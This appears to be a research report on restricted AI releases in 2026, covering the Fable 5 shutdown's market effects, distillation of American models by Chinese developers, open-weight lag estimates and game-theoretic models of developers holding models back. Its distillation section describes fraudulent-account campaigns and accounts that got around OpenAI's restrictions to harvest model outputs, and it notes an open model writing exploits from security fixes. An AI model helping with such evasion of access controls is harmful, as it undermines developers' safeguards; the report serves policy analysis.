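Vercel publishes each developer's share of tokens and its share of spending, calculated at list prices. In June, open-weight developers had 29% of the tokens on its gateway but less than 4% of the spending. Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61%, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. OpenAI's share of tokens fell at the same time, so customers' spending per token on its models rose relative to the gateway average. This is roughly what we would expect if some companies had moved their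 hardest tasks from Fable 5 to GPT-5.5.

This isn't strong evidence, because Anthropic's 61% was also close to its share in April, and June includes eleven days before the shutdown. Still, a customer that wanted the best available model had more reason to choose GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 than GLM-5.2, and Anthropic kept the revenue from those who chose Opus. OpenAI may have been the main beneficiary, but much of the commentary overlooked this possibility and treated the shutdown as a contest between the United States and China.

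GLM-5.2's daily volume on the same gateway grew about fiftyfold between 16 June and the end of the month, and the model was the eleventh most used in the final week. But the number of customers grew much faster than the number of tokens, which suggests that many were trying the model out. The analyst Poe Zhao, quoted in *Quantitative Analysis*, expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that companies would move only some of their work to GLM-5.2.

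### Did customers come back?

When Fable 5 returned in July, its daily volume on Vercel's gateway recovered almost exactly to the level before the shutdown, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Anthropic's share of spending recovered to 65%. However, nine in ten of the teams that used Fable 5 in July hadn't used it before.

The figure is not enough to support that conclusion. If 1,000 teams used Fable 5 in June and 10,000 used it in July, nine in ten of the July teams would be new even if every June team had returned. To find out how many left, Vercel would have to check which models the June teams used in July. It could then compare them with similar teams that had never tried Fable 5, to separate the effect of the shutdown from the general shift towards cheaper models.

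Fable 5 also returned with stricter filters, which sent many coding tasks to Opus 4.8, and a cap on subscribers' weekly use. The blog Rentier Digital describes a test by the benchmark project BridgeMind in which only three of twelve debugging tasks reached Fable 5. The others counted as failures, and the model's debugging score dropped from 86.2 to 25.9. Customers who stayed away in July may have disliked the filters or the price rather than feared another shutdown. Even among companies that use Ramp, a payment card provider, Fable 5 accounted for only 8% of spending on Anthropic's models that month, compared with 28% for Opus 4.8, according to figures published by Willison (2026).

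GLM-5.2 kept its customers, and its use on OpenRouter rose from about 300 billion tokens a day in late June to 495 billion in early August, more than twice the total for Opus 4.8, Tunguz found. Use of Chinese models as a group also kept growing after Fable 5 returned. They accounted for about 60% of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter in July, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 28% on 24 June to 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, which cautions that one gateway isn't the whole market.

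This growth could mean that the shutdown did lasting damage to American developers' reputation for reliability, or that cheap models were taking over routine work regardless. The second explanation fits the whole period better, since the growth started before the shutdown and continued after it. In July, open-weight developers' share of spending on Vercel's gateway more than doubled to 8.6%. Nearly all of the increase went to Z.ai and Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 that month. But Google accounted for most of the share that the leading American developers lost, and it hadn't withdrawn anything.

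A wider group of companies changed more slowly. Fortune (2026) reported that 6.1% of Ramp customers that spend on AI paid in July for platforms that give access to open-weight and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Each company counts once, however many tokens it uses, so a few heavy users can't dominate the figure.

### Do limits on American releases help Chinese developers catch up?

Several investors and commentators thought the US government had given China an advantage. They included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who complained about the timing, according to *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026). They argued that businesses choose the best model they can rely on. If the government decides from week to week who may use American models, businesses will build on Chinese ones, and Chinese developers will gain revenue, experience and a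 community of programmers who make tools for their models. Those gains would help them train better models, which would attract more customers.

The first step is plausible. Companies began to examine how much they depended on a single developer, and some experimented with open-weight models as a precaution. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technologist of Mozilla, told Hindustan Times that the episode was a "shot across the bow". A company that has set up a second supplier may keep using it after the emergency, particularly if it is cheaper.

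Cost alone can explain some of the examples, though. Kitson mentions that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek, and that Coinbase and Shopify deployed several Chinese models. All three did so to save money, and might have done the same even if Anthropic and OpenAI had released everything on schedule.

The later steps are weaker because the shutdown immediately narrowed the gap between the best models customers could buy, but not the gap between the best models developers could build. Taking Fable 5 off sale didn't make it any less capable. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) notes that GLM-5.2 scored roughly where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had six months earlier, and takes this as a sign that the usual six-month lag was intact. Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier in July, but Moonshot can't have paid for its training with revenue from customers it won because of the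 June shutdown.

Limits on release don't normally affect training. OpenAI had already built Sol when it agreed to the preview, and the public waited only 13 days longer. But the order to Anthropic also barred the company's foreign employees from its two best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If those employees used the models in their research, the order could have slowed Anthropic's development as well as its sales. The order lasted less than three weeks, and a year-long one would be much more likely to slow development. It would also cost Anthropic revenue that it could otherwise spend on chips.

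Chips limit what Chinese developers can gain from such an opening, too. Every extra customer needs computing power, and American export controls make advanced chips hard for these developers to get. A developer that can't serve a sudden increase in customers has to turn some away, slow the service or raise prices. GLM-5.2 is also less economical than its price suggests. In a comparison cited by *Quantitative Analysis*, it used about 42,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5 used 16,000.

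Open weights get around part of this problem, because any cloud company with spare chips can run the model. Some charge less than the developer does. Hindustan Times found DeepSeek charging $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model while another provider charged $0.18. Chinese models can therefore be used far more than their developers' own capacity would allow, but much of the revenue then goes to the cloud companies, and the developers can't spend it on their next training run. A long cutoff of US models would probably increase the use of Chinese models more than it would increase the money available to develop better ones.

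Access to Chinese models may not stay dependable either. Hindustan Times reported that China's government was considering its own controls on foreign access, which could include stopping people abroad from downloading new open-weight models. Customers could keep the models they had already downloaded but would have to look elsewhere for newer ones.

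## Does restricting access make a model harder to copy?

While Claude Fable 5 was offline in June 2026, rivals couldn't train on its answers. American developers and officials accuse Chinese companies of training on American models' answers on a large scale. If rivals depend on this training, a restricted release should slow them down. Several researchers who build or study open models think the training is useful to rivals but not essential.

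### What distillation can and can't transfer

In distillation, a follower sends a stronger model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The term originally meant training a student model to match the probability a teacher model gave to every possible next word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that customers of commercial models don't see enough information to do this, so a competitor has only the text. Companies also distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

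A model's text output alone can still transfer a lot of its ability to another model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models trained on its output, using two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and a set of difficult science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
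| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Small student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scored almost as high as R1 on MATH but much lower on GPQA, where the smallest student wasn't far above the 25% expected from guessing. Skills that consist of clear steps seem to transfer better than broad knowledge. R1 was also easier to copy than OpenAI's or Anthropic's models because it shows its full reasoning.

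Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less computing power. It doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Distillation is also a poor substitute for reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's, so the follower has to pay for that training itself. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on the open model Olmo 3, thinks copied answers help most early on, when a developer moves into a field where its model is weak. He argues in *How distillation is used today* that distillation has become less important as developers have done more reinforcement learning, and adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher.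 *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) similarly describes distillation as an efficient way to start training a model to reason, but far from the main reason for Chinese developers' progress.

### What restrictions take away

A developer that hides its model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, probably withholds the most useful material for training a copy, because the reasoning shows how to reach an answer. Lambert says the answers alone would be very hard to train on. According to Interconnects, Google probably stopped showing Gemini's reasoning because it feared distillation.

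Customer checks make accounts harder to get, and large-scale distillation requires many accounts. A single prompt may look harmless, so developers look for patterns across large numbers of requests. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including business customers' data, to detect misuse spread over many requests, which should also make distillation easier to spot.

If Fable 5's filters flag a request as distillation, Anthropic has the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer it and informs the user. A follower can still learn from Opus 4.8, so the filters protect only what Fable 5 does better. If Lambert is right about teacher models, the follower may lose even less than would be expected from the difference in the two models' scores.

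Restricting access to selected users almost completely prevents rivals from training their own models on the newest model's outputs. Only about 200 vetted organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview by early June, and one that sent millions of similar prompts would have stood out. Price is a much weaker barrier. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. If they were all output tokens, they would cost $2.5 million at Opus 4.8's price, $5 million at Fable 5's and $12.5 million at Mythos Preview's.

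A restriction should matter most for a skill that no other available model has. If several companies sell models that are good at coding, a follower can learn from any of them. In April 2026, Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits was much rarer. GPT-5.5 came close to matching it, but the public version had filters against requests for exploits. Those filters were meant to stop attackers, but they probably also kept followers from collecting the answers they would have wanted most.

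### The accusations and the numbers

In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work and said DeepSeek's methods were becoming more sophisticated, according to the Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes OpenAI as saying that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its restrictions. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Yusuf Mahmood told the same committee in April that Google and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

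Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had high confidence in these attributions, partly because technical data matched the companies' staff and infrastructure, but outsiders can't check them.

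Lambert considers DeepSeek's share negligible. He estimates that the other two companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's comparable training set had 20 billion tokens, so the two companies had enough data to improve a model noticeably if they used it well. He warns that volume is a crude measure, because training on a teacher model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse.

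Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic is right, this is an unusually clear case of a rival reacting to a release, though in its development work rather than its launch dates. MiniMax could react this way only because it could get access to the new model. With only an announcement, MiniMax would have known what to aim for but would have had no outputs to collect.

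Anthropic claims that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. But the amount a company took doesn't match the strength of its models. Anthropic attributed nearly 80% of the exchanges to MiniMax, yet Z.ai, which Anthropic didn't accuse, released the strongest open-weight model in June. Z.ai may have distilled Claude without being caught, or used other companies' models.

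*Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a post on the blog Interconnected (unrelated to Interconnects), draws on visits to most of China's leading AI developers. It reports that the independent ones distill because they lack good training data and few companies in China sell it. Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi can use data from their other businesses. The post says gated or delayed releases of models like Mythos would "[n]ot really" change the situation. It expects a temporary setback for the independent companies and less harm to the large ones. This is one observer's judgement, but it suggests that a restriction affects some followers much more than others.

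### Did Moonshot copy Fable 5?

On 22 July, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to develop K3, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. He also said Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models.

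Moonshot denied the accusation. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected it, but argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited K3's own technical innovations.

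Braden Hancock argues that Moonshot had too little time to train on Fable 5. The June shutdown strengthens his point, because it left the model on sale for only about 18 days before K3's launch. Moonshot might have added a small amount of Fable 5 output late in training, so the accusation could be true without explaining why K3 was good. Lambert thinks training on Fable 5's outputs probably had no impact on K3. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, he writes that distillation from American models in general contributed relatively little at most.

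There is better evidence that K3 learned from some version of Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers. Models pick up such phrases from their training text. The finding doesn't point to Fable 5 in particular, because that text could have come from an older Claude model, which would fit Anthropic's February accusation, or from Claude's answers on public websites.

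### How far behind are open-weight models?

If restrictions slow followers down, the lag between the best closed and open-weight models should grow. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for 1 January to 28 May 2026.

For each day, Epoch AI finds the open-weight model with the highest score so far on its Capabilities Index, then finds the last date when the best model of any kind wasn't significantly better. The time since that date is the day's lag, and Epoch AI averages these lags over the whole period. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so by score alone, K2.6 was at least five months behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

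The four-month figure is lower than this example because Epoch AI resolves uncertainty about the scores in followers' favor. It re-estimates the scores many times from random selections of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of these estimates. If Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's score to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

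AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, instead compares the release dates of models that did about equally well on hacking tests. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the 32-step simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best at hacking even at release. AISI's overall range of four to seven months therefore understates DeepSeek's lag on the network attack.

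| Measure | Date or period | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | Best available each day | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index | January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| AISI's hacking tests | January to September 2025 | Several | 6–10 months |
| AISI's hacking tests | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
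| Epoch AI's furniture assembly test | September 2026 | Not named | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The last two figures, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, come from different tests, so they don't show that followers fell further behind after the summer. The estimates may also be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This may be because developers of open-weight models tune them more to the public tests.

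A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the leader is. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index after only 3.4 months, but Fable 5 was already 9 points ahead of both. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

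### Did the lag change when leaders began withholding models?

It is too early to tell. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four, which is consistent with restrictions slowing followers down, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, when almost two-thirds of the 2026 period had passed. The one-month increase is also small compared with the two months a stricter test would add.

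AISI found that open-weight models' lag behind closed models became shorter. This may not be evidence about restricted access, because the closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched came out between November 2025 and February 2026, before Mythos Preview. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

In May, Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Epoch AI's October estimate of GLM-5.3's lag is at the low end of that range, which implies that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of March or April at the latest. A fair test of the restriction would be how long open-weight models take to match Mythos Preview's April capabilities.

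Rivals' models may still become dangerous before they catch up with the leader's. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for about $1,000 per exploit. Writing an exploit from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but anyone can download GLM-5.3.

### Why a late release makes followers look faster

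Most of these lags are measured from the day the leader releases its model rather than the day it finishes it. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and a follower releases an equally good one in September, eight months later. If the leader keeps its model internal until April, the measured lag is only five months, although the follower hasn't become any faster.

The measured lag is the real gap between when the two companies finish their models, plus the time the follower takes to release its model, minus the time the leader takes. If leaders hold models back for longer, the measured lag falls even if researchers work at the same speed as before.

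The calculation changes if the follower needs the leader's answers. Suppose a second follower does need them, and always takes five months from the day it gets access. The table compares it with the first follower, which works independently.

| | Leader releases in January | Leader releases in April |
|---|---|---|
| Independent follower catches up in | September | September |
| Measured lag | 8 months | 5 months |
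| Follower that needs the leader's answers catches up in | June | September |
| Measured lag | 5 months | 5 months |

In the right-hand column, both followers catch up in September and appear to be five months behind, but holding the model back delayed only the dependent follower, by three months. We could tell them apart only if we knew how long each took when the leader released its models immediately. If the measured lag shrinks as leaders wait longer, that suggests followers don't need access, while a steady lag suggests that they do. Real followers are probably somewhere in between, since they can learn from the leader's older models while they wait for the new one.

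The measured lag behind Mythos depends on the starting date. If an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview on 7 January 2027, the lag will be nine months counting from Anthropic's announcement but only seven counting from the general release of Fable 5. It would be longer still counting from the day Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. If a developer never releases a model, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, there is no release date to count from. Epoch AI's index also leaves out models without enough public test results. When the leading model is left out, followers are compared with a weaker one and look closer to the leader than they are.

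## When can a leading developer afford to hold a model back?

A leader that holds back a finished model risks a rival releasing an equal one first. Suppose that, until the rival releases its model, it has the same chance of doing so every week. If the average wait is *m* months, the chance of a release within *d* months is 1 − exp(−*d*/*m*). A two-month delay then gives the rival a 39% chance of releasing first if the average wait is four months, and a 15% chance if it is twelve. The number of rivals matters as much as their speed. If three independent companies each needed twelve months on average, the first release would come after four months on average.

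### How long is the lead?

Suppose a leader gains 10 from a two-month delay, because it prevents misuse and the bad publicity that would follow, but would lose customers worth 40 if a rival released first. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the chance of a rival releasing first is below 25%, which means the expected time until a rival's release must be at least seven months. The leader should release immediately if it expects a rival's release in four months and wait if it expects one in twelve.

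However, the leader doesn't know which case it is in, because it can test its rivals' public models but not the ones they are still training. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it expected a lead of six to 18 months in cyber capabilities. OpenAI came close to an early version of the model 16 days later.

The length of past leads varies widely depending on which rivals the leader is worried about. The Decoder put the median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index at about seven weeks since February 2024, while GPT-4 had led for about a year. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have been four months behind on average in 2026. Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, though Epoch AI found that the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The table treats each of these lead times as random.

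| Basis for the estimate | Average wait | Chance of being beaten during a 2-month delay | During a 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median lead since February 2024 | 2.3 months | 58% | 92% |
| Lag of open-weight models | 4 months | 39% | 78% |
| Lag of Chinese models | 7 months | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-4's lead | 12 months | 15% | 39% |

The timing of rivals' releases isn't completely random. If Chinese developers always took exactly seven months, a two-month delay would carry no risk from them. But one of the closest rivals may already have a nearly finished model when the leader announces its own. In that case, most of the risk falls in the first few weeks, and a leader that gets through those weeks without a rival release has some reason to think its lead is long.

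How much a leader loses by releasing second also depends on how quickly it can respond. It can respond quickly only if its safeguards are ready. It could then release its own model within days of the rival's launch and might lose 10 instead of 40. In the example, this would justify waiting even with an average lead of four months, since the expected loss would be only about 4.

### A head start for defenders

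The value of 10 for waiting was invented, but *The Oracle's Gambit*, by Landolt and colleagues, calculates what waiting is worth when the danger is cyberattacks and the developer gives the model to defenders first.

The developer moves first. It either chooses how many weeks, zero or more, the defender will have the new model before everyone else gets it, or never releases the model to anyone. Then a defender and an attacker work on the same software flaws for 48 weeks, and each can attempt one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users take about nine more weeks to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work out an exploit from the shipped patch. A week of attacks on one flaw does one unit of damage, or less once some users have installed the patch. The attacker tries to maximize the damage and the defender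 tries to minimize it. The developer's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a fixed amount for each week of delay.

Nobody has measured how often an AI model completes such steps, so Landolt and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to simulate a panel of five security experts, which estimated the rates from benchmark results and system cards.

| Chance of completing the step in a week | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
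|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Build an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

A step with a 31% chance of success each week takes 3.2 weeks on average (1/0.31). If both sides use Mythos Preview, the attacker has an exploit after about seven weeks, while the defender ships a patch after about ten. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the attacker needs almost 12 weeks, so the defender usually ships first.

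Landolt and colleagues calculated that the defender benefits from having a better model than the attacker, but not much from both sides having better models. When both moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's welfare hardly changed. With two flaws to fix, the best head start for the defender with Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which brought the frequency of attacks back down to 0.27. With one flaw, 12 weeks was best. When they repeated the calculation with other capability estimates within the panel's range of uncertainty, some head start was best in 80% to 95% of cases. For comparison, nine weeks passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and its general release of Claude Fable 5, which had filters.

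The case for some head start is stronger than the case for any particular length. Landolt and colleagues assumed a delay penalty of 0.05 a week, which they chose from the range in which neither immediate release nor the longest possible delay is best. Over 24 weeks the penalty comes to 1.2, compared with a gain of 3.48 for the defender. They also assumed that the developer counts the defender's whole gain as its own. A company that counted only a third of it would do slightly worse with the 24-week delay than with an immediate release.

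The game has no rival developer, so the defender's head start always lasts as long as the leader planned. The delay cost can represent sales lost to competitors, but it is the same every week. If a rival arrives at random after four months on average, a head start planned for 24 weeks has a 75% chance of ending early and lasts 13 weeks on average. If the rival takes twelve months on average, the chance of ending early falls to 37% and the average head start rises to 19 weeks.

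A leader that still held its model back after the rival's release would keep losing sales without protecting anyone. It would do better to promise a head start that ends when a rival releases an equal model, but in the game the developer has to fix the length in advance. The effect of a rival's release also depends on its safeguards. GPT-5.5's filters probably preserved much of the defenders' head start over ordinary attackers, whereas an open-weight model of the same strength would have ended it.

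### Can two companies hold back together?

The leader could wait longer if its rivals waited too. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if every competitor did the same (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh published that September, works out when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government's help. That paper is about the pace of development, whereas the developer that Landolt and colleagues study has already built its model.

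Each company chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any time. Its capability, *A*, is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold also rises, at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, as researchers and institutions learn to handle more capable AI. There is no danger while both companies are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable company is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits. The risk grows or stays the same as the leader moves further above the threshold.

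Until a disaster happens, company *i* earns profits at the rate exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), where *j* is its rival. Its profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both companies earn more if they advance together. Company *i*'s expected payoff is

*V*ᵢ = ∫ exp(−*rt* − Λₜ) × exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ) d*t*

over all future time. Here *r* is the rate at which the company discounts later profits, and exp(−Λₜ) is the chance that no disaster has happened by time *t*. Research itself costs nothing, so the only reasons to slow down are the danger and the rival's likely reaction.

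The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the threshold onwards. "Pacing" means staying level with the threshold.

| Effective hazard | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5 | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

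The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each company gets when both race. If the danger is smaller than that, racing is worth the risk. The upper cutoff is the growth a company gives up if it paces while its rival races. If the danger is larger than that, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because it shrinks racing's advantage over pacing. With *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

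Between the cutoffs, the companies have a coordination problem. Both do better if both pace than if both race, but neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to keep racing. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9 and *r* is 3. A company then gets 0.400 times its initial rate of profit if both pace and 0.345 times if both race. If a company with a small lead slows down alone until its rival catches up, and both then race, it gets 0.340 times. It therefore makes sense for a leader to hold back only if it has good reason to think its rival will too.

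Even then, the leader has to give up its lead. In the pacing equilibrium, the company that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader decides whether to wait. If the leader is already too far above the threshold, it would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

### Why secret progress makes pacing harder

So far in the model, each company can see immediately how capable the other is. Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag, *L*, during which new capability stays secret, earns no money and creates no danger. A company that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap.

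Suppose the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold and the other numbers stay the same. One unit of time is how long a company at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability. Pacing is still worth 0.400. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, secretly racing is worth 0.345 with no lag, 0.395 with a lag of 0.5 and 0.410 with a lag of 1, so pacing breaks down once the lag exceeds about 0.6. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag, and above the upper cutoff, it can hold however long the lag. Racing also remains an equilibrium at any lag, so a shorter lag can make pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

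Holding models back in secret therefore makes joint restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies commit to revealing their internal progress before deployment, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the company. Rivals would then see a burst of progress early enough to respond, even if customers waited just as long for the model. By this reasoning, a developer that announces a restricted model does less harm to cooperation than one that keeps it secret.

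In the model, neither company can learn anything useful from the other's results, so it leaves out an important drawback of such openness. GPT-3 may have sped up Google and DeepMind by about six months, mostly by showing them what was possible. An evaluator could limit this effect by reporting only whether a company had kept to an agreed pace, not what its newest model could do, but rivals would have to trust the evaluator.

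More transparency can also backfire by tempting each company to let the other stop first. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each company learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If the delay is long, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects its own stop to persuade the other in time. Faster detection solves this problem but creates the temptation to wait. Fudenberg and Koh find that when companies only partly trust each other to be rational, somewhat faster detection can make an early stop impossible, while much faster detection makes it possible again.

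In Armstrong and colleagues' older model, ignorance led to better outcomes, but each team chose only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can react to one another, which is more realistic for large AI developers.

### What would a month of delay have to achieve?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much a delay would have to reduce the danger of catastrophe before a company would accept the delay. In the model, three equal companies each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable during a "takeoff", the period from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at one company destroys all three. Otherwise, each company keeps its business, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much as a single company's business. A one-year head start multiplies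 a company's odds of winning the prize against a given rival by 2.5, so arriving first helps but doesn't guarantee the prize.

Companies acting together would accept another month of delay if it cut the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the takeoff) by at least 0.25 percentage points. A company that is racing would accept the delay only if it cut the hazard by at least 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 reflect the general preference for earlier profits, 0.5 arise because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 come from the prize.

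| Scenario | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows down alone | 0.06% for that company, 35% for the others | Differs by company | 57% |
| All follow a common rule that allows a delay of up to 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| All follow a common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
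| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan also gives a 4.1% risk under a common rule, but only if every company uses 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%. With that much safety work, the risk from racing would also fall, to 53.6%, so the 4.1% shouldn't be compared with the 75%.

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so 0.06% of a company's computing power at the end of a 69-month takeoff would be more than the whole company had at the start, even though the figure looks like a complete stop.

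The 75% is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18 months and the three companies, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offered the figures "for the sake of example". Gan also assumed that racing companies spend 50% of their computing power on research, and then set the strength of the prize so that they would choose to. The paper therefore shows how much companies would have to care about winning to behave this way, but it can't predict how fast real companies will race.

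Gan did calculate the 5.8%, but from inputs that are just as uncertain. How much a delay reduces the danger depends on how quickly safety research progresses, and Gan chose that rate so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would lower the risk to 40%. The 40% also comes from the AI Futures Project, which gave it for a different policy, a government limit on each company's risk. If safety research achieved nothing, extra months would only prolong the danger, and in Gan's model companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

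If the risk from racing were 25% instead of 75%, the common rule would reduce it to 3.8%, preventing 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. The prize would also matter less. In the main case, removing the prize closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but only 39% if Gan first makes each company count all the danger it creates. The average of the two is 65%, and it drops to 44% when the risk from racing is 25%. If that risk is below about 12%, the prize isn't needed to explain the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe were 5% to 10%, though the surveys didn't ask about a takeoff at full speed.

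The most important finding for a single leader is that it achieves little by slowing down alone. When one company slows almost to a stop, the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound all three companies. Society might still value that reduction highly, but the company would give its rivals a much better chance of winning the prize.

### Where the models agree, and where they fail

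In all three models, holding back is worth more if others stay behind or hold back too. In Landolt and colleagues' model, the defender needs the attacker to stay a generation behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the leader needs a rival that will match its pace, and in Gan's, the companies need a rule that binds them all. None of the models supports a long delay by a leader whose rivals are about to release equally capable AI systems without safeguards.

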